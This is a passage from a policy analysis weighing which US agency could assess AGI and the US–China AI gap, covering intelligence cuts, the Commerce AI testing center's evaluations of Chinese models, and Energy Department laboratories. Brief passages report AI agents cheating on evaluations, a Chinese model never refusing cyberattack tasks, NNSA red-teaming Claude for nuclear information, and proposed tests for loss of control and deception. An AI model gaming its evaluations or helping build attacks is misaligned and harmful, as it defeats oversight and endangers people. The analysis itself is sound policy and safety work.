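The cuts hit the NIC especially hard. About 20 of its people left or lost their posts, including senior officers who oversaw analysis of Russia, China and Europe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026). Gabbard had already dismissed the council's chair and vice chair in 2025, after a report on a Venezuelan gang contradicted the president. The loss of the China officer probably matters most for an AGI assessment, because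 that officer would normally lead an estimate on Chinese AI.

The NIC still has a legal duty to produce estimates, which must include agencies' alternative views. The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, quotes the statute in its letter to the congressional intelligence committees (*Steady State Letter to SSCI and HPSCI*). A DNI therefore can't lawfully abolish the estimates, but can leave very few people to write them. The council was still working in March 2026, when it helped prepare the annual threat assessment that ODNI (2026) gave Congress.

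Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, became DNI in August 2026 and has begun to reverse some of the damage. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer 2026) reports that he wants to return the office to its "traditional" functions, including coordinating the agencies. By early November he was asking some former staff to come back, mainly people his predecessors had returned to their home agencies, according to an NBC News report quoted in *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (Political Wire 2026). He also leads the Super Intelligence Force and, according to *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi 2026), is temporarily running the White House cyber office.

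As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that Clayton has revived Global Trends or the group that produced it. The IC still has its estimating procedure, though probably too few experienced people to carry it out, and it no longer has the long-range unit. Like ONA, it would have to rebuild before it could assess AGI.

### What the June memorandum assigns

The agencies have a recent presidential order to study foreign AI. In June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (The White House, 2026), which is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. One paragraph requires the DNI to prioritize collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI. This covers everything from chips to finished applications, as well as foreign governments' AI policies, wherever these threaten US national security, economic security or competitiveness.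 The Secretary of State must then work out how to share the findings with allies.

This remit is broader than ONA's because it includes economic threats as well as military ones. But the memo doesn't mention AGI or require any comparison with the United States. It also sets no deadline for the DNI's analysis, although many of its other tasks are due within 90 or 120 days. The DNI could satisfy the memo with good reports on Chinese models and never ask how long an American lead would last.

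The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, has a different job under the same memo. Its AI Security Center must work with the DNI and the Pentagon and Energy secretaries to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect their most advanced technology. The partnerships might involve sharing intelligence on threats, staging mock attacks on AI systems, helping vet employees or strengthening data center security. The 120-day deadline for setting them up passed in early October. The NSA also helps decide which models count as frontier models under a separate executive order.

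The NSA's technical skill and contacts with companies would make it useful to the assessment, but they are not enough reason for it to do the assessment itself. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government work, says the agency has one of the government's deepest pools of cyber talent. NSA staff could find out whether a company's model weights are easy to steal, or spot a Chinese company using thousands of automated queries to copy an American model's abilities. Both findings would be important for estimating how long a lead would last. But NSA staff would not normally judge what the lead is worth or how Beijing's leaders would react to it. That is work for political, economic and military analysts, most of whom would come from the CIA, the NIC and other parts of the IC.

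### What the law forbids and allows

Intelligence agencies focus on foreign countries, but half of this comparison is domestic. The main rules are in Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and President George W. Bush amended in 2008. It protects "United States persons", which include citizens, permanent residents, and any company incorporated in the United States unless a foreign government directs and controls it. The order therefore protects every American frontier developer.

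An intelligence agency may collect, keep or share information about a US person only under procedures the attorney general has approved. The CIA and most other intelligence agencies also may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about Americans' domestic activities. The CIA therefore couldn't recruit an engineer at an American company to find out how much of the company's research AI now does. It couldn't demand the figures openly either, because the law that created the CIA denies it subpoena powers.

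The order still leaves considerable room. Subject to those procedures, agencies may use:

- public information, such as research papers and the safety reports that companies publish with their models
- information that a company agrees to provide about itself
- foreign intelligence that involves a company, such as evidence that Chinese hackers have entered its network.

Congress also defined "national intelligence" to include information gathered inside the United States, if it concerns more than one agency and bears on national security. So the law restricts how an agency collects information, but it doesn't forbid an intelligence analyst from comparing American AI with Chinese AI, and estimates leave out the American side mostly by custom.

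Some members of Congress may have wanted to change the custom. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) contained a section titled "Net assessments of the People's Republic of China", but the final law seems to omit it. The China provisions in the text published by the Senate Intelligence Committee include an estimate of Chinese biotechnology but no net assessment.

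A company could volunteer information such as its internal test results, its division of computing power between research and customers, and its estimate of how much AI speeds up its work. An AGI assessment wouldn't need customers' conversations, which a company would have less freedom to share because the Stored Communications Act limits what providers of communication and computing services can give the government without legal process or the customer's consent.

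It would need clear permission from the companies, however. A company that lets the NSA test its data center's security hasn't necessarily agreed to let analysts use its research figures in a paper for the president. The DNI would have to negotiate that use separately, and the company could refuse.

Agencies can also buy information from commercial data brokers, including records of people's locations and web browsing. Curlee and Feinberg argue that ODNI's rules set no real limit on these purchases. In principle, an analyst could use phone locations to work out which researchers had moved to a secret project. NSPM-11 prohibits using AI for unlawful surveillance but wouldn't necessarily rule out a lawful purchase. Even if the lawyers approved, the first company to find out would probably stop cooperating and warn the others.

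The agencies have already lost some of their access to foreign information because of this kind of distrust. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect foreigners' communications with the compelled help of American companies, and they can search the results for Americans' messages. Curlee and Feinberg reported in July 2026 that lawmakers had let the authority expire because they didn't want Pulte to control it. If an AGI office made the IC look more interested in American companies, Congress might restrict the foreign collection that is the best reason for choosing the IC.

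Analysts' professional habits would be another obstacle. Griffin quotes Sherman Kent, an early CIA analyst, who thought intelligence officers should keep policymakers informed and analyze alternatives "without indicating choice". That approach suits net assessment well, but an analyst who reports that American export controls have failed, or that American companies are too easy to steal from, is judging the government's own performance. Intelligence analysts have little practice at that, and the president can fire their director.

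### Supplying the foreign half

The IC could avoid most of these problems by writing only about foreign AI and giving the result to an office elsewhere, which would add an assessment of American AI. The agencies already have to do much of this work. NSPM-11 requires the analysis of foreign AI, and a 2023 law, reproduced in AGORA's *Expanded Annual Assessment of Economic and Technological Capabilities*, broadened a yearly assessment of China's economy and technology. A full estimate of China's progress toward AGI wouldn't need new legislation, because a committee chair or a senior official can request one.

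How Beijing would react to an American breakthrough depends partly on how large it thinks the American lead is. A China analyst who knows nothing about that lead would be guessing, much as the senators were in 1990 about a war against Iraq. The agencies already lend many of their people to ODNI, and they could lend a few China analysts to the AGI office for the length of an assessment. Those analysts could see the American figures under the office's rules, test its assumptions about Beijing, and send questions they couldn't answer back to the agencies' collectors.

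## The case for the Commerce Department's AI center

An AGI office would need somebody to assess American AI, even if it had good intelligence on foreign AI. The AI center in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, tests American and Chinese models itself and has published estimates of the gap between them. Most of its supporters want to give it more money and a basis in law so that it can test more models. They aren't asking for a long-range AGI office, although the Institute for Progress comes fairly close.

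### Three names in three years

The center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In March 2024 its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said its mission was to reduce the risks from AI models, with an emphasis on watermarks that would distinguish synthetic from real content, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with the institute on safety evaluations of their major models.

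In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the department's AI center the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept its testing and guidelines, but Lutnick shifted its focus toward national security risks and foreign AI, and told it to argue against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. In July the administration's AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

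The center's third name came from an order President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" everywhere except in statutory documents. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines the new term by the existing legal definition of AI. By October 12, the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The name is misleading because it gives the center no new duty to study superintelligence or AGI.

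### The nearest thing to a charter

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks for the center, including leading assessments of the capabilities of US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and "the state of international SI competition". NIST described this task in almost the same words in 2025, so the latest renaming did not change the task.

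The center's mandate comes closer than any other current one to a charter for a net assessment of AI, because it covers both American and foreign AI and isn't limited to military matters. Neither the Pentagon's AGI committee nor the DNI is required to compare the two, and ONA's old directive was about military capability.

The center's mandate sets no time horizon, doesn't specify who the assessment is for, and doesn't require the center to estimate how much a lead in AI would add to economic growth or military power. A commerce secretary could interpret the mandate's phrase "the state of international competition" broadly enough to include all of that. But a later secretary could drop the task as easily as Lutnick rewrote the mandate in 2025.

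The center seems to take the task seriously. In a presentation of its AI work, NIST (2026) listed tracking strategic competition between the United States and China as one of the center's five focus areas. The center also chairs a task force on testing AI for national security risks, which gives it working contacts in the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the NSA.

### Testing DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

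In April 2026 the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The American models in the comparison were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

The center then tested GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on June 16. The center finished its assessment on July 8, about three weeks later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.5 and two newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

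These are the main scores from the two evaluations, in percent and rounded:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 | 39 | 46 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser engine) | – | 21 | – | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 44 | 42 | 60 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
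| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 74 | 75 | 79 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| FrontierScience (expert-level science problems) | 74 | 75 | 72 | 80 | 79 | 83 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 90 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46 | – | 63 | – | 79 | – |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 scores within five points of every American model on GPQA-Diamond, but gets about half of Mythos Preview's score on PortBench. The center also ran three math competitions, but all six models scored between 92 and 100 percent on them, and tests that easy can hide a large difference in ability.

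To combine the results, the center borrows item response theory from exam design. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. The center fits all the abilities and difficulties at once, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, which works out to about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

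The center also uses the scale to estimate how many months a model is behind American ones. It finds an older American model with about the same ability and counts back to its release. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so it was about six months behind. In cybersecurity it was similar to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so it was about four months behind.

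Two readings are too few to show that Chinese developers made up two months between the spring and the summer. The tests also changed. DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, which the center's results for GLM-5.2 don't include. Some of the apparent progress may come from leaving that test out.

### What a long-range analyst could use

These reports are most useful for giving an analyst a starting gap that doesn't rely on the developer's own figures. By DeepSeek's account, its model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, while the center estimated a gap of eight months. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while the center committed to its tests before seeing any results. Two of the center's tests, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, use material that isn't public, so a developer could not easily have trained its model on the answers.

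The GLM-5.2 assessment also helps show how fast dangerous abilities spread. An ability that first appears in a closed American model becomes available to everyone once an open-weight model matches it, which took about four months in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building working cyberattacks, and people who run it on their own computers can remove its safeguards. A president deciding when to harden power grids or banks would want to know whether that interval is getting shorter.

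Price affects how widely Chinese models are adopted in other countries. The center could compare costs on seven tests. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of them, and across all seven its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more.

The two reports leave out much of what an AGI assessment needs. They don't cover unreleased models, computing power, research speed-up or security against theft, and they don't estimate the value of a lead. The center provides the initial gap for Gan's equation, but not the rate at which know-how leaks across it.

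The center fits straight trend lines to each country's best models, starting with the release of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to support reasoning. Extending those lines would give a simple forecast. But this assumes that progress continues at the same pace, which automated AI research would probably change.

A November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went slightly further. CAISI wrote that the release showed "growing depth" in China's AI sector, because more Chinese companies were reaching the domestic frontier. A net assessment would examine in more depth why that was happening and whether American limits on chip exports could slow it.

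### What its supporters want

The fullest argument for the center is in a budget proposal by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. It begins with the spring 2026 release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were far better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. Experts had warned about such capabilities for more than a year, but the White House had to put together a task force in days, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos.

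IFP thinks the government needs an expert team to track AI progress and international competition, and says "this function largely doesn't exist". It wants officials to have a clear picture of future capabilities, what it would take to build them and what threats they might pose. One sample question is how far American developers are ahead of Chinese ones and what that means for export controls. This work is a good part of an AGI office's job, though IFP doesn't mention AGI or propose looking decades ahead.

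The proposal also explains why it helps to have people who run tests themselves. A model's score depends partly on the software that testers build around it, so they have to experiment to find out what the model can do. They also have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning, because the model may have brute-forced a solution, or failed only because the question was faulty. The center has published research on how AI agents cheat on evaluations. A company's chart would be much less likely to mislead an analyst who has caught a model cheating than one who reads only the summary.

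IFP argues that with several times its present budget, the center could help the intelligence agencies decide what to collect on foreign AI projects and produce first-rate analysis of the competition, but that with a smaller increase it could do only basic research on the subject. The center is not yet ready for the larger role. As of November 2026, it had no permanent director and its officials were informally reporting to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

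The center also already works with AI companies. It is their main government contact for testing, and several frontier developers have signed voluntary agreements with it. For the GLM-5.2 comparison, it tested versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview that had some safeguards turned off and aren't available to the public. A company may find it easier to share such a version with a civilian standards agency than with the NSA. The center's staff can also discuss unclassified results openly with outside experts.

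OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. In 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the endorsers of an earlier bill to establish it in law, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). This is decent evidence that the companies trust the center, but it is easy for them to support because it can't regulate them or force them to hand anything over. Their support might weaken if it started sending the president papers on how easily a spy could steal their models.

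### The House bill

On June 18, 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the latest bill to put the center into law, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363; U.S. Congress, 2026), with cosponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. The bill would give the center its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and bring back the initials CAISI.

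The committee approved a revised text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). Several of its provisions would suit an AGI office:

- The director must assess trends in AI development in the United States and in adversary countries, comparing their systems against "key artificial intelligence capabilities milestones" that the director chooses.
- An annual report to Congress must describe the state of international competition. It must also cover important capabilities that the director expects AI systems to "plausibly possess in the upcoming years".
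- The director may send assessments and recommendations directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, and takes part in any White House process on AI policy.
- The center may run classified tests as well as unclassified ones. Its present mandate has it lead only unclassified evaluations.

The choice of milestones could be the most important of these. The director could adopt the signs that Sarma and colleagues proposed, such as the automation of more than half of AI research. Congress would then learn every year how close each country was to reaching them, and the president could get the same comparison through the National Security Council.

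Obernolte's original draft, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), already included the comparison and the forward-looking report. The revision gives the DNI and other officials a role in defining which AI systems the law covers. That role might help the center work with the intelligence agencies.

The bill has limits as a charter for long-range work. "Upcoming years" could mean two years or fifteen, and a cautious director would probably choose two. The bill would also expire five years after enactment, so the center could easily close before the end of the period covered by a 20-year assessment. The bill gives the director no regulatory power, and it forbids governments to use what a company shares with the center to regulate that company. These provisions should make companies more willing to share, but officials couldn't base a rule on an alarming finding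 from that information.

The committee put off a decision on how much money to authorize. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte thought the bill provided too little money for the center's responsibilities, but he withdrew an amendment to raise the amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican and a cosponsor, also favored an increase and promised to work on it.

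As of early December 2026, the full House does not appear to have voted on the bill. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page in a science policy tracker, lists the committee's approval as the last action. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. The 2024 bill also cleared the committee and went no further. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also have a draft framework that would put the center into law along with rules for frontier models. But that draft would override many state AI laws, which could make it much harder to pass than a bill the committee approved 29 to 0.

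### Present dangers and distant ones

The center has a mandate to focus its national security tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". An AGI office would also have to consider dangers that nobody can demonstrate yet, including a large-scale loss of control over AI systems that do their own research. Staff used to demanding proof might dismiss such dangers until it was too late to prepare.

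The wording is less of an obstacle than it looks, because the phrase applies to the task on voluntary agreements and unclassified tests, while the separate task on international competition has no such limit. H.R. 9363 omits the phrase. Testing can also show when a distant danger is getting closer, if the center repeats the same tests often enough to establish a trend. IFP expects AI to keep improving at automating AI research, and the center could start measuring that now.

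The center's focus on current models is a bigger problem. Its DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi evaluations all concern models that companies had already released. A small staff with a new Chinese model to test this month will keep putting off a paper about 2035, and Congress is unlikely to complain about the delay. The center would need a few analysts who have no testing deadlines but work alongside the testers and can ask them what a score means.

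### Promoting the industry it assesses

The center also has to represent US interests abroad, oppose foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. Only one of the five focus areas in NIST's March 2026 presentation, tracking competition with China, is mainly about assessment. The other four involve spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging its use abroad, and keeping it secure. An analyst might hesitate to write that Chinese spies could easily steal a leading American model while colleagues were urging foreign governments to buy American AI. ABC News reported that some critics already worry that the center's findings could be softened to please the industry.

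Readers couldn't easily correct for such a bias because they wouldn't know its direction. Officials promoting American AI abroad would like the American lead to look large, while a company that wants lighter regulation may prefer the lead to look small so that any delay seems dangerous.

The center's published evaluations are the best evidence that it can be fair. It ran GLM-5.2's math tests with Z.ai's own recommended prompt, which improved the scores. It reproduced some of both Chinese developers' results to check that it had set up their models correctly. It also reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world at its release and that DeepSeek V4 was usually cheaper than its American rival, findings that an office promoting American products would have played down or left out. PortBench is harder to judge, because it shows one of the widest American leads and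 outsiders can't inspect it.

Even if the center measures a lead fairly, it may not judge fairly what that lead is worth, and there is no benchmark to check that judgment against. Outside scrutiny would be the main safeguard, but the center has stopped publishing its research.

H.R. 9363 would reduce the conflict somewhat. Its list of duties doesn't include opposing foreign regulation or promoting American standards abroad, and it requires the center's publications to follow NIST's internal review procedures where practicable. Supporting continued American leadership in AI would still be part of the center's job, though, and the secretary could still assign it the advocacy separately. The Commerce Department could reduce the conflict further by moving the advocacy to another office. The secretary would still oversee both offices, so the bill's most valuable provision for an unwelcome assessment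 would be the director's right to send it straight to the National Security Council.

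## The case for the Energy Department's national laboratories

Under its present mandate, the Commerce center leads only unclassified tests. The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories have computers on classified networks, scientists who already work with secret material, and a long history of judging foreign weapons programs. Nobody seems to have proposed them as the home of a long-range AGI office, but two senators want the department to test advanced AI systems and advise Congress on whether superintelligence is likely, which would be part of such an office's work. The rest of the case is based on the laboratories' nuclear weapons work.

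### Who owns and runs the laboratories

The government owns all 17 laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. According to a commission report published by the Department of Energy (2015), the government decides what research the country needs, and the contractor provides the people, facilities and management to carry it out. The arrangement goes back to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

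A contractor can keep a physicist on one problem for 30 years more easily than a federal agency can. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), these centers must have a long-term relationship with the agency that supports them, which should help them recruit and keep experts. They are also exempt from many federal limits on pay and hiring. Their contracts can last for decades. The company that runs Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, won a competition in 2006 and can stay until September 2031, according to the Department of Energy's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracts*. When a new contractor takes over a laboratory, most of the scientists usually stay.

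The three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, belong to the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear stockpile. The department's Office of Science oversees ten others, including Argonne and Oak Ridge, which do mostly unclassified research, and other branches oversee the remaining four. Some science laboratories have enormous computers, but the weapons laboratories have classified facilities and deep knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so Horizon considers them possible homes for classified AI testing. An AGI office that had to read secret reports on Chinese AI would probably belong in one of them too.

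### Scientists and classified computers

The 17 laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 US Senate bill. Most aren't AI specialists, but an AGI office would need experts in other fields too. If a company or a foreign government announced that AI had solved a hard problem in fusion or materials science, someone at a laboratory could judge whether the result was real and how much it mattered.

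The laboratories were also the first places to run frontier models in classified settings. Early in 2025, Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer, which has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor and AI chips, to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by August it was running OpenAI's o3 model there for all three weapons laboratories. The planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and checking safeguards against biological threats. An AGI office could use a model on such a network to analyze secret reports without sending them to a company's servers.

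The department's advantage in computing and data has shrunk. Senator Luján's office (2023) described it as the only agency with the computing and data to build and test advanced AI. By May 2026, eight leading AI companies had agreed to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to a White House fact sheet. A laboratory also learns less from running a finished model than it would from building one. The weapons laboratories have some experience with building, since they jointly trained a single model without sharing their data. Sandia Lab News explained that each laboratory trained a copy on its own files, and software averaged the copies' weights after every round. That experience is useful but falls far short of developing a frontier model.

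### Livermore's Z Division

The government founded Livermore, its second weapons laboratory, partly because of a bad forecast. The physicist Edward Teller recalled that until the fall of 1949, most leading scientists and the intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union couldn't build an atomic bomb before the 1960s. Then American planes detected radioactive debris from a Soviet test, more than a decade earlier than the experts had expected.

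In 1965 the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's predecessor, signed a memorandum on working together. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory set up a group called Z Division to give the intelligence agencies technical assessments of foreign nuclear programs. At first the division relied heavily on physical evidence, such as radioactive samples from Soviet and Chinese tests, and developed ways to tell whether a bomb was atomic or thermonuclear (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2002).

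As the intelligence agencies began to worry about more countries, Z Division put regional and country experts on teams with weapons scientists and engineers. The scientists knew which steps in making a bomb were hard, and the country experts could help explain why a government wanted one and what it might give up to get it. The division also gave technical advice on controlling exports that could help a weapons program.

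A similar team could work on Chinese AI. An engineer who had trained large models would judge whether a developer could have trained its latest model on the chips it reported or must have used others. A China specialist would judge whether Beijing was likely to give that developer more chips, and what it would expect in return. Working in the same office, they could challenge each other's assumptions before either finished a draft.

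Other work at Livermore came closer to net assessment because it included American forces in the analysis. In the 1960s its scientists studied whether US warheads could survive a nuclear-tipped interceptor. In the late 1970s the laboratory developed Janus, a battle simulation in which two opposing players gave orders in real time. Its later Counterproliferation Analysis and Planning System models how a country makes weapons of mass destruction and identifies the steps or factories essential to making them. An AGI office could build the same kind of model for China's AI industry to find out whether a shortage of memory chips, chipmaking equipment or electricity would slow it most.

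Livermore's account is a celebration of the lab's history and includes no assessments that turned out to be wrong, so it can't show how often the teams were right. Assessing AI also differs from assessing bombs in two important ways. A nuclear test produces debris and seismic waves, but a developer that finds a better training method may leave no physical trace. And Livermore's scientists could interpret foreign bombs because they had designed American ones, whereas the people with equivalent experience in AI mostly work for frontier developers.

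### The nuclear-risk work with Anthropic

The department has completed at least one substantial project with a frontier developer. In April 2024 NNSA staff began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which here meant trying to make the model reveal dangerous nuclear information. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic thought no one had used a frontier model in one before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

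After a year of this, the two sides built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. Anthropic described the steps:

1. NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to use it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
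3. Anthropic generated test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. NNSA checked the results against the correct labels.
4. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the test.

The more than 300 made-up prompts suited both sides, because NNSA couldn't reveal secrets and Anthropic didn't want to hand over users' conversations. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2 percent of the time overall.

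The classifier's record of zero false positives is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test included few harmless prompts. The classifier missed 5.2 percent of the worrying prompts, and those misses made up 3.8 percent of all the prompts, so about 73 percent of the prompts must have been worrying. That leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless conversations would still have nearly a one-in-ten chance of flagging none of the 80. Real users also ask about nuclear power or the news much more often than about building a bomb. When Anthropic tried the classifier on real conversations, it flagged some harmless ones about events in the Middle East. A second system, which looked at several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them.

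The project shows that weapons experts can turn secret knowledge into something a company can use. That method may be more valuable to an AGI office than the classifier. A laboratory could give a company a list of questions about its unreleased models or automated research, and the company could answer without handing over its raw records. But Anthropic's account omits the red team's findings about Claude, and the project covered only one danger from existing models.

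### What the department already has to do

NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, gives the Energy Department several tasks but puts it in charge of few of them. The White House told the president's science adviser and the budget director to write a plan for secure computing by early September, in coordination with the Energy Secretary and others. The plan should include new high-security AI computing centers and a test range for national security uses of AI, if the money is available. The memo doesn't specify who would run the test range. If a weapons laboratory ran it, analysts there could watch what large teams of AI agents could do over several weeks, which would help them estimate the military value of a lead in AGI.

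The Energy Secretary must also help set up exchanges of data and models among national security agencies, and develop AI for national security missions through the Genesis Mission. President Trump created the program in November 2025 with an order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. It will link the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform, according to FedScoop's *Trump order calls for integrated AI platform led by Energy secretary, OSTP* (2025). The Secretary has to find the computers, the first data and models, and companies willing to help. The program's goal is to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade.

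By its first anniversary, the Genesis Mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions and had brought a new supercomputer, Lux, online at Oak Ridge, according to the Energy Department's own fact sheet. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects in areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*).

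None of this requires the department to assess AGI or foreign AI, but the Genesis Mission could provide good evidence. If AI begins to greatly speed up science, the department should be among the first to notice, and it could compare fields. AI might greatly speed up the design of new materials but help much less with fusion, where researchers still have to build and run large machines. An AGI office would need such comparisons to estimate how much a lead in AI would add to economic growth. The office should be careful with the department's own totals, because officials will want to report progress toward doubling productivity.

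### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Energy Department within 90 days of becoming law. The program would cover AI systems that took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train. Its main provisions are these:

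- Developers would have to take part. On request, they would have to give the department a system's code, weights and training data, and details of how they trained it.
- Nobody could release a covered system without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million a day.
- The program would offer classified tests for dangers such as loss of control, deception and use by foreign adversaries.
- Within 360 days the department would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and it would update the plan at least once a year.
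- The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill's program would also do long-range assessment, helping Congress determine whether AI systems could become superintelligent or escape human control. It would propose ways to prevent or manage this, "including potential nationalization". The bill's definition of superintelligence is close to that of AGI, since it requires AI that at least matches people across most domains or tasks, but the AI must also be able to work alone for long periods and potentially change itself in ways that could defeat human control.

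These powers would give the department far more information than the Commerce center gets from voluntary agreements. They would probably also cover some unreleased models, because the definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run. But a company might argue that a model it kept for its own research wasn't "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" and so fell outside the law.

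The bill has two major gaps as a charter for an AGI office. It doesn't require any comparison with China, and its reports would go to Congress, although the president would make many of the most important decisions. Asking the same staff to assess superintelligence and propose nationalization would also give companies a strong reason to contest every finding.

Congress has previously considered putting AI evaluation in the department. A 2024 bill, described in AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) entry, would have required the department to evaluate AI risks as part of a program costing $2.4 billion a year for five years. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

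The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. In September 2026, after AI agents broke into public websites and systems, the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House wouldn't act on AI before the elections. Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX". As of early December 2026, the bill does not appear to have had a vote, and it will lapse in early January if Congress doesn't pass it.

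### Political questions and sponsors' money

Laboratory scientists can judge whether a Chinese developer can build something better than they can judge what Beijing would do with it. It would help to add China specialists, as Z Division added country experts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has also studied foreign doctrine for using nuclear weapons, which is partly political. But even a team of scientists and China specialists at Livermore would know little about wages, elections or trade unless the laboratory hired for those subjects too. Z Division gave its assessments to the intelligence agencies, which had their own political and economic analysts, so it didn't have to combine all these subjects into one judgment for the president.

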